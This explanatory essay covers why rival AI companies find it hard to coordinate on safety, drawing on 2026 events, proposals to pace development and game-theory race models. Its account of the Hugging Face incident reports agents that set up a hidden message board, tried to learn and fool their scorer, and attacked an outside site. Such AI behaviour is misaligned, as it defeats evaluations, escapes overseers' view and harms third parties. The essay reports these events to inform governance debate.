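# Why competing AI companies struggle to coordinate on safety

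## What AI companies would coordinate on, and how the question came up in 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful of firms do this, and most of them are American. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta competes largely through open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese developers trail the American leaders.

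AI companies compete for customers, researchers and investors, and many of their leaders say this competition pushes them to move faster than is safe. Yet the companies have made few binding agreements to be more careful. Coordination here means that competitors adjust their conduct on safety to one another's. This can be as minor as passing on a warning or as demanding as accepting a shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

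### Five kinds of coordination

The least demanding kind of coordination is sharing information about threats and incidents. A company that discovers a new way of attacking its models, or catches a model breaking out of a test, tells the others. Some of this already happens. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had joined forces against Chinese attempts to replicate their proprietary work. The companies were protecting their own trade secrets, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle news that embarrassed one of them. Even so, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, told Semafor's conference that his staff monitored information-sharing in AI.

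Testing one another's models requires more of companies, because the tester sees a rival's product before it goes on sale. In a July interview with The Economist, Musk suggested that developers give competitors early access to new models so that they can look for security risks, as Sharma (2026) recounted in *From AI race to AI brakes*. A milder option is for companies to give their models to the same outside evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, published a report on this basis in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, and METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks independently) deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

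Under common safety standards, companies would measure the same dangers in the same way and meet the same minimum requirements for security and monitoring. Hassabis proposed an industry-wide body for this in July. Agreeing on what counts as safe enough is difficult because a standard that suits one company's methods may burden another's.

Under conditions for release, a company whose model fails the standard's test keeps the model off the market until it is fixed, and loses sales in the meantime.

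Limits on the pace of development apply earlier, to the training and research that precede any product. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Rivals cannot easily observe whether a company is keeping to such a limit. Pacing is also the kind of coordination that looks most like what the law forbids. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an opponent could characterise pacing commitments as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

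The order is only rough. A company might well prefer a short joint pause to letting a rival's engineers loose on its unreleased model.

### Some economic terms, and four obstacles

Much of the argument over coordination uses terms from economics. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A factory that dumps its waste into a river saves the price of a filter, but the fishermen downstream lose their catch. A public good is something people can use whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. The standard example is a lighthouse, which guides every passing ship, even if the ship's owner contributed nothing. A market failure here means a situation in which each party makes a sensible choice, but together those choices leave everyone worse off than they could have been. If every boat on a fishing ground takes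 as much as it can this season, the stock collapses and every crew ends up poorer than if all had held back, but no crew gains by holding back alone.

Frontier AI might fit these terms. A serious accident would harm many people who own no shares in the company responsible, and a published safety technique helps rivals as much as the company that published it. People disagree about whether the fit is good enough to justify an agreement.

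Four obstacles stand in the way of one:

- Trust: a company that slows down cannot readily tell whether its rivals have slowed down too.
- Antitrust law: the law against agreements that suppress competition may forbid the very bargain that would slow everyone equally.
- Credible commitments: a company can drop a safety promise once it becomes expensive, so others have little reason to rely on it unless breaking it would be costly or impossible.
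- Differing views of risk: a company that thinks the danger small will see little reason to pay for reducing it.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

People had called for a slowdown before, most prominently in a 2023 open letter that Musk signed. In July 2026, people inside the companies raised the problem in large numbers, when 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

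The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political methods that would be needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or commit their employers to anything.

Even so, senior figures signed the statement, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. None of the first twenty signatories listed works for SpaceXAI. Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, valued the statement for establishing common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

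### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In the same month, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published on August 26.

OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit software flaws to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because of an oversight. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for a way to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a software repository they all shared, and turned the repository into a message board. About 1,200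 agents used it between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Press accounts have misreported the episode. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the victim. More often, accounts say the agents broke in to steal the answers. METR concluded that the attack grew mainly out of the agents' efforts to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for any of their tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained by the wrong route. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for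 the others.

The researchers spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. The scope ended on July 13 and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. There were so many transcripts that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI published its own report the same day, covering the events before and after that week. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), one of the report's main disclosures was that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

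The model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an agreement between companies covering only the conditions for release would not have applied to it. No law required OpenAI to tell its competitors or the public, either. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who wants to make such reports mandatory, complained that he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented because reporting is still voluntary, as quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

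### Amodei's essay of September 12

By early September, slowing down had support at the top of OpenAI too. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and publicly warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives.

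Four days later, Amodei (2026), the head of one of the competing companies, made a proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

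Amodei had thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now he thought an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

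1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, such as METR, ongoing access close to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
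2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

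A company can embed evaluators without any agreement with its competitors. The plan needs them for verification, because without someone inside, no company could confirm that another was honouring a limit. Democratic coordination does involve agreement among rivals, which raises antitrust issues. The lawyer Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, read the essay as a request for an antitrust waiver. Amodei's own wording was softer. He wrote that it would be "helpful for the U.S. government to mediate or at least ...", a line quoted in Townhall's hostile column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he wrote that the most effective method was to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation, unlike voluntary agreement, would also cover the unwilling ones.

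He also said democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. For the global step, he outlined agreements of increasing difficulty, reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

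### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

All three replied on X within nine hours. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) timed the posts and concluded that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. The posts don't fully support that conclusion, and they differ from one another.

Musk responded first, writing "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. He did not mention evaluators, a limit, or anything that SpaceXAI would do. He also reshared his interview about rivals reviewing one another's models, which is not one of Amodei's three steps.

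Altman went furthest, writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduced. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. His post thus supported the general aim and the first step, but it did not mention limits agreed between companies or a deal with China. The next day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements and thought shared standards would lead to better outcomes, but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. He still named no limit that OpenAI would accept jointly with a competitor. However, OpenAI had already slowed somewhat unilaterally after an accident of its own. It had paused training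 of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

Hassabis responded in the evening, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed working through. In his full post, carried in NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026), he tied the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. He endorsed the essay's direction and one specific measure, common standards, but he did not promise to admit embedded evaluators to Google DeepMind or endorse a limit on pace.

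On Sunday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also backed independent auditors, but insisted that a handful of entities must not control the frontier. Suspicion of that was already spreading. Late on Saturday night David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. If they did not, Berkowitz quoted him as writing, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to bend regulation to their own advantage. The dispute has since come to include a class action over an alleged agreement to slow down. In November Amodei published a second essay on the subject, proposing principles for legislation.

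## The case for agreement: competition as a market failure

When Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, he assumed that slowing down alone is viable for a company. People who favour an agreement think it often isn't. They argue that even if the leaders of every company sincerely want more safety, each company may still do best by racing, because its best move depends on what its rivals do.

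### Two versions of the race

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must either pace or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for them in arbitrary units, with A's payoff first. The payoffs cover everything the companies care about, including the chance of a disaster.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

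If B paces, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by pacing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Appeals to conscience won't help, because the payoffs already reflect how much the companies care about doing right. A promise won't help much either, because even if B believed that A was going to pace, B would still do better by racing.

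Now lower the lone racer's payoff from 10 to 7 and leave everything else alone.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 8, 8 | 1, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

If A expects B to pace, A now prefers to pace too, since 8 is better than 7. Once both are pacing, neither has a reason to stop. But if A expects B to race, A still prefers to race, since 4 is better than 1, so a race is just as stable once it has begun. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to leave and chase a hare.

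If B paces with probability *p*, A earns an average of 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) by pacing and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) by racing. Pacing therefore earns A more only if A is over 75 percent confident that B will pace. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns A more however confident it is that B will pace.

It matters which game the industry is in because the remedies differ. Companies in a stag hunt need reassurance. Public endorsements like those of Musk, Altman and Hassabis would do some good, and outside evaluators who could confirm that a rival was pacing would do more. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs. A penalty of 3 for racing alone would be enough, since it turns the 10 into a 7. (Companies that face each other repeatedly can also penalise a cheat by racing later, if they find out about the cheating in time.)

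### What makes cooperation easier

Prisoner's dilemmas between companies are often good for everyone else. Two shops in a price war would both be better off with higher prices, but their failure to coordinate benefits their customers. Antitrust law keeps companies competing where competition benefits consumers. A race that lowers safety is more like pollution, because it harms outsiders as well as the companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses this comparison to identify when cooperation is justified.

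The three authors, all affiliated with OpenAI at the time, identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, meaning each company's confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four correspond to the four payoffs in the tables. Starting from the stag hunt above, a change of 2 in any one of them cuts the confidence that a company needs from 75 to 50 percent:

| Factor | Payoff in the stag hunt | Value that cuts the needed confidence to 50 percent |
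|---|---|---|
| Shared upside: pacing together is worth more | 8 | 10 |
| Low exposure: a company that paces alone loses less | 1 | 3 |
| Low advantage: a company that races alone gains less | 7 | 5 |
| Shared downside: a race that everyone joins is worse | 4 | 2 |

Shared downside means that bad news can help companies cooperate. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face makes them expect a general race to turn out worse, so they become more willing to risk pacing. Liability for harm lowers the gain from being the only one to race. Customers who pay extra for safe products reduce the losses of a company that paces while others don't. Askell and colleagues also cited OpenAI's 2018 pledge that, if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A rival that believed the pledge would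 have had less to fear from slowing down.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to expect cooperation, while visible distrust leads to more distrust. Cooperation is harder when companies are closely matched, because a small betrayal could put one of them ahead. Askell and colleagues admitted that their scheme treats cooperation as all or nothing. Real companies can spend slightly more or less on safety, and it may be unclear whether one has kept its side of a bargain.

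### Whether racing alone really pays

The most common objections to the market-failure argument amount to saying that 10 is too high a payoff for the lone racer.

The winner may not take the whole market. Companies that enter late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the rules to settle, and some business research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues acknowledged this and said their paper analyzed the more pessimistic cases, in which coming first is at least moderately valuable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, gave reasons to think that it is. An early product collects data from its users, which improves the next version. Customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. And a company with better internal models can use them to build the next model faster.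 That last advantage has become much more important since 2019, and Amodei gave this development as his first reason for pacing.

Another objection is that a company bears part of the harm. After a disaster, it would lose customers, face lawsuits and possibly go out of business. Choi and colleagues included this in a model of two companies deciding when to release a product that might be unsafe. Releasing early wins a company a larger share of the market, while waiting lets it run more tests and watch what happens to its rival. A company whose product causes a catastrophe pays for some of the damage.

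A monopolist that pays for only some of the damage it causes can still have the right incentives, because it also captures only some of the benefit. If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the company receives a quarter of the total benefit, so its incentives match society's if it pays for a quarter of the damage. When two companies compete, each may release the technology too early for fear of losing the market to the other, even if their joint interest matches society's. At a higher, middle range of risk, the companies instead hold back too much, each hoping that the other will go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. When the risk is high enough, neither releases early, whether they compete or coordinate.

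How much a company's own exposure restrains it depends on how large it thinks the danger is. If it thinks the danger is large, that restraint might be enough. But a company can't lose more than it has, so Askell and colleagues expected companies to give too little weight to the very worst outcomes.

Safety can also improve a product. Drug companies compete to reach the market first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability and customers already make failures expensive for them. But customers have a harder time judging AI products, and many of the people an AI system could harm aren't customers.

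Safety and performance probably conflict more in some products than in others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) represents the conflict with a number, θ (theta), which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Safety carries a heavy "tax" when θ is high, but little or none when θ is low or negative. The paper's example of the second case is the driverless car, which nobody will buy unless it is safe. Competition for customers would make such products safe without any agreement. This might be true of chatbots that give reliable answers, but the argument is harder to apply to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

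Making safety easier to achieve might not solve the problem either. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model, by Robert Trager and others, in which researchers find a way to align AI systems with little sacrifice and every company adopts it. Companies can then increase either safety or performance without reducing the other. Competition pushes them towards performance, which can leave them no safer than before. But companies that have already reached their maximum performance can't trade safety for more of it, so any improvement in safety reduces the risk.

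### How close rivals make each other dangerous

The tables take the payoffs as given, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives the danger from features of the race.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

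Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and a µ of 2, and both know that team A's capability is 1.5 and team B's is 1.2. B can reach a score of 1.2 by dropping every precaution. To avoid falling behind, A must therefore keep its safety level at or below 0.3. A wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

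Suppose instead that each team knows only its own capability. With these settings, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability in equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing its choice alone. A then chooses 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent.

That example covers one pair of capabilities. Across all possible pairs, the average chance of disaster is 42 percent when everyone's capability is public, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows even its own. Ignorance helps because cutting precautions always adds to the danger but affects who wins only if the teams happen to be close. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to discount the gain from cutting precautions by the chance that the teams aren't close, while a team that can see a rival just behind it doesn't have to.

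In the model, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with ability. With two teams and public capabilities, halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, and with five teams it is still 60 percent under complete ignorance of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, as well as agreements to move away from the equilibrium.

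These teams cut corners even though they suffer from a disaster as much as anyone. The model's weak point is its rule that the higher score always wins, which makes even the smallest lead worth a great deal of risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this rule in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They kept the trade-off between safety and performance but added luck, so that a trailing competitor sometimes wins. They called how much a small lead matters the "decisiveness" of the race. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners helps little, and competitors mostly stay careful.

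Luck also changes how information affects safety. If rivals learn that their capabilities are far apart, both relax, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. Their paper is about states and military technology, with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth, in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, started a space race by showing the Americans that they were close behind.

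An agreement that relies on outside evaluators would probably reveal something about the capabilities of each company's unreleased models. Based on these results, that would reduce the pressure to race if luck plays a large part in who wins, but increase it if a lead of a few weeks decides the outcome. AI could be moving towards the second kind of race if automated research lets a small lead grow quickly.

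Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which carelessness by the loser, not only the winner, can cause a disaster. Each competitor then invests less in safety, because more of the benefit goes to others. This seems more realistic than a model in which only the winner's carelessness matters, because any company's agents can break out of a test.

### What happens when companies copy success

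Equilibrium models may assume more foresight than companies have. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have been doing well. Developers in the model work through a series of steps towards a large final prize, with a smaller benefit for whoever is fastest at each step. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains, and at each step they may be found out and earn nothing for that step. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

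When the race is short and the final prize dominates, the outcome depends on how likely the setback is. If unsafe developers move at 1.5 times the safe speed, there are three ranges:

- Above a 78 percent chance of a setback, safety is best for the developers as a group, and it also spreads.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, developers as a group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
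- Below 33 percent, unsafe development spreads and also leaves the developers better off.

The lower boundary is a one-in-three chance of losing everything, because that risk exactly cancels the 1.5-fold increase in the rate of return that a developer gets by going 1.5 times as fast. The upper boundary is much higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize whenever it meets a safe one. In a long race, where the benefits of each step count for more than the final prize, safe strategies do much better.

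Only the middle range is a market failure in the sense used here, and Han and colleagues warned that regulation outside it would either do nothing or hold back useful innovation. But the 33 percent boundary shouldn't reassure anybody about AI, because it is based on the developers' average payoff, and the most they can lose is their winnings. A 30 percent chance of catastrophe would not be acceptable if the public's losses were counted. *To regulate or not* reports that the results hold when the racers share the setback among themselves, but that still leaves out the losses to everyone else.

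The group's later work is more favourable to agreements. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe development suppressed some beneficial innovation. Punishing it only where developers had made a voluntary commitment reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range without that side effect.

One member of the group has since tested a version of the race on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of losing out at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the experimental group. Neither of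 the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses was supported. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent made as many unsafe choices as those facing 60 percent, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being ahead made a player less likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and barely so. The participants were also volunteers playing for small sums, who may not behave as a company's board would. Still, people who match their opponent's last move are behaving as one would in a stag hunt, and a single unsafe choice could start a race among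 such people.

### How much an agreement could change

In 2026 economists began to ask how large this market failure might be. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total among more companies shifts resources towards speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of companies, the expected value of building powerful AI turns from positive to negative for each of them. They race anyway, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. This might explain how executives can warn about AI while spending billions on it. It can also give a company a selfish reason to want rules that bind every company, including itself, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in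 the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When three companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they instead decided how much computing power to put into making models more capable by a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. The rule does not account for harm to the public, so even purely self-interested companies would agree to it.

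Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so those figures are inputs and only the comparison is a result. The model separates two causes of racing. Each company bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and each wants to win. Removing the desire to win before the other cause eliminates more than 90 percent of the gap in risk. When the two possible orders are averaged, the desire to win accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent instead of 75.

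I would not lean heavily on that split.

Gan did not measure how badly companies want to win. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the part of the danger that falls on others account for only 0.0075 of the reduction a company passes up, and Gan attributed the rest to the contest. But a company that thought the danger was small would race just as fast, and this method would wrongly count that belief as a desire to win.

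The two papers differ on what one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Audits might make each company more careful, but each would still gain as much from speeding up.

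Gan's most surprising result is that if every company immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. This openness differs from the public knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams see how capable their rivals are but can't use what the rivals know. Real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals would also read the published discoveries.

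### Which game the companies are in

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closest to identifying when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. In the paper, two companies that care only about their profits choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, and each can see and respond to what the other does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the leading AI model gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

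When that risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. When it's high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster progress on safety and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain.

In one middle-range example, the leader waits for its rival to catch up. If the rival then joins it in pacing, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and ends up with 0.3396, compared with the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 percent, but a company that expects the worst of its rival will still refuse to go first.

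The basic version has no prisoner's dilemma. When two evenly matched companies start level with safety knowledge, they can sustain pacing whenever both would benefit from it, because each can respond to a betrayal by racing. The dilemma arises in the middle range if companies can hide their progress for long enough. How quickly rivals can detect cheating therefore matters at least as much as the size of the prize.

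In the low-risk range, by contrast, both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither gains by agreeing to pace. "Low" here refers only to the profits that the companies would lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took any of society's losses into account. If they take none into account, a risk that is intolerable to the public may still be too small to persuade them to agree.

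## The case against agreement: market discipline and the fear of a cartel

Three days after Amodei's September essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on X that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace and can do so by itself, according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it more secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added.

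If Zuckerberg is right, the lone racer's payoff of 10 in the prisoner's dilemma is much too high. A company that cut corners would lose customers, pay damages to the people it hurt, and lose its best staff to more careful employers. An agreement would then be unnecessary. Other critics call an agreement dangerous, because the companies writing the rules would profit whenever a competitor couldn't meet them.

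### Customers who avoid unsafe products

*Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg as writing, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." An agent reads its user's email, spends money and changes code, so one that ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. According to the French technology site Clubic, Zuckerberg made a comparison with cars, saying that refusing to sell a faster car until it is safe is quite different from giving up on building better cars. He also said that Meta devotes most of its computing power to products for its users rather than to AI that improves itself. If so, competition for customers can draw resources away from the research that worries Amodei most.

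Sacks made a similar argument in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some raw power for reliability.

Market discipline works best when the customer is the one at risk. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and customers would want those faults fixed. But someone who wants to break into a company's network will prefer a model that helps. And no customer was using the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

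OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after that attack may nevertheless be the best evidence for Zuckerberg's position, since an outsider bore the harm and OpenAI reacted without any agreement. But it reacted only after the accident, which did little economic damage. Learning from accidents is a reasonable way to make products safer only as long as the accidents stay small.

Customers also have to be able to tell which products are safe. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A business that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing this happen. If all customers together run a billion tasks, it will happen about 1,000 times. Buyers who can't see the difference won't pay more for a safer agent, so its developer can't recover what it spent on safety.

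Zuckerberg's answer is independent evaluation. Meta already uses outside evaluators in several areas, and he says "other labs can just do this too". A company can have its models examined without its rivals' permission, but it can also choose a lenient examiner or keep an embarrassing result to itself.

Users can't reject a product over evidence they have never seen, and Meta has been accused of hiding such evidence. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits in which US states alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust and consumer protection law, wrote that jury trials had shown Meta concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers (Khan, in *Slippery slop*).

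### Liability for harm

Liability can work even if customers don't notice a danger in advance. Suppose a company can spend $5 million to eliminate a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, which is an expected damage of $10 million. A company that would have to pay for the damage will buy the precaution, and no regulator has to work out what the right precaution is. The Townhall column also prefers liability to audits because an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. It criticizes Amodei's essay for not mentioning product liability.

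People with no prior relationship to an AI company can also sue it. Khan pointed out that AI companies are already subject to the law, since companies have a duty not to act negligently or recklessly, executives can be personally liable, and several judges have let cases against AI companies proceed past the first stage. But she doesn't think existing law is enough, and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

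But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the damage in the example above were $1 trillion and the company could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage would be $10 billion, but the company's expected payment would be only $1 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $5 billion on a precaution that was worth twice that to society. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

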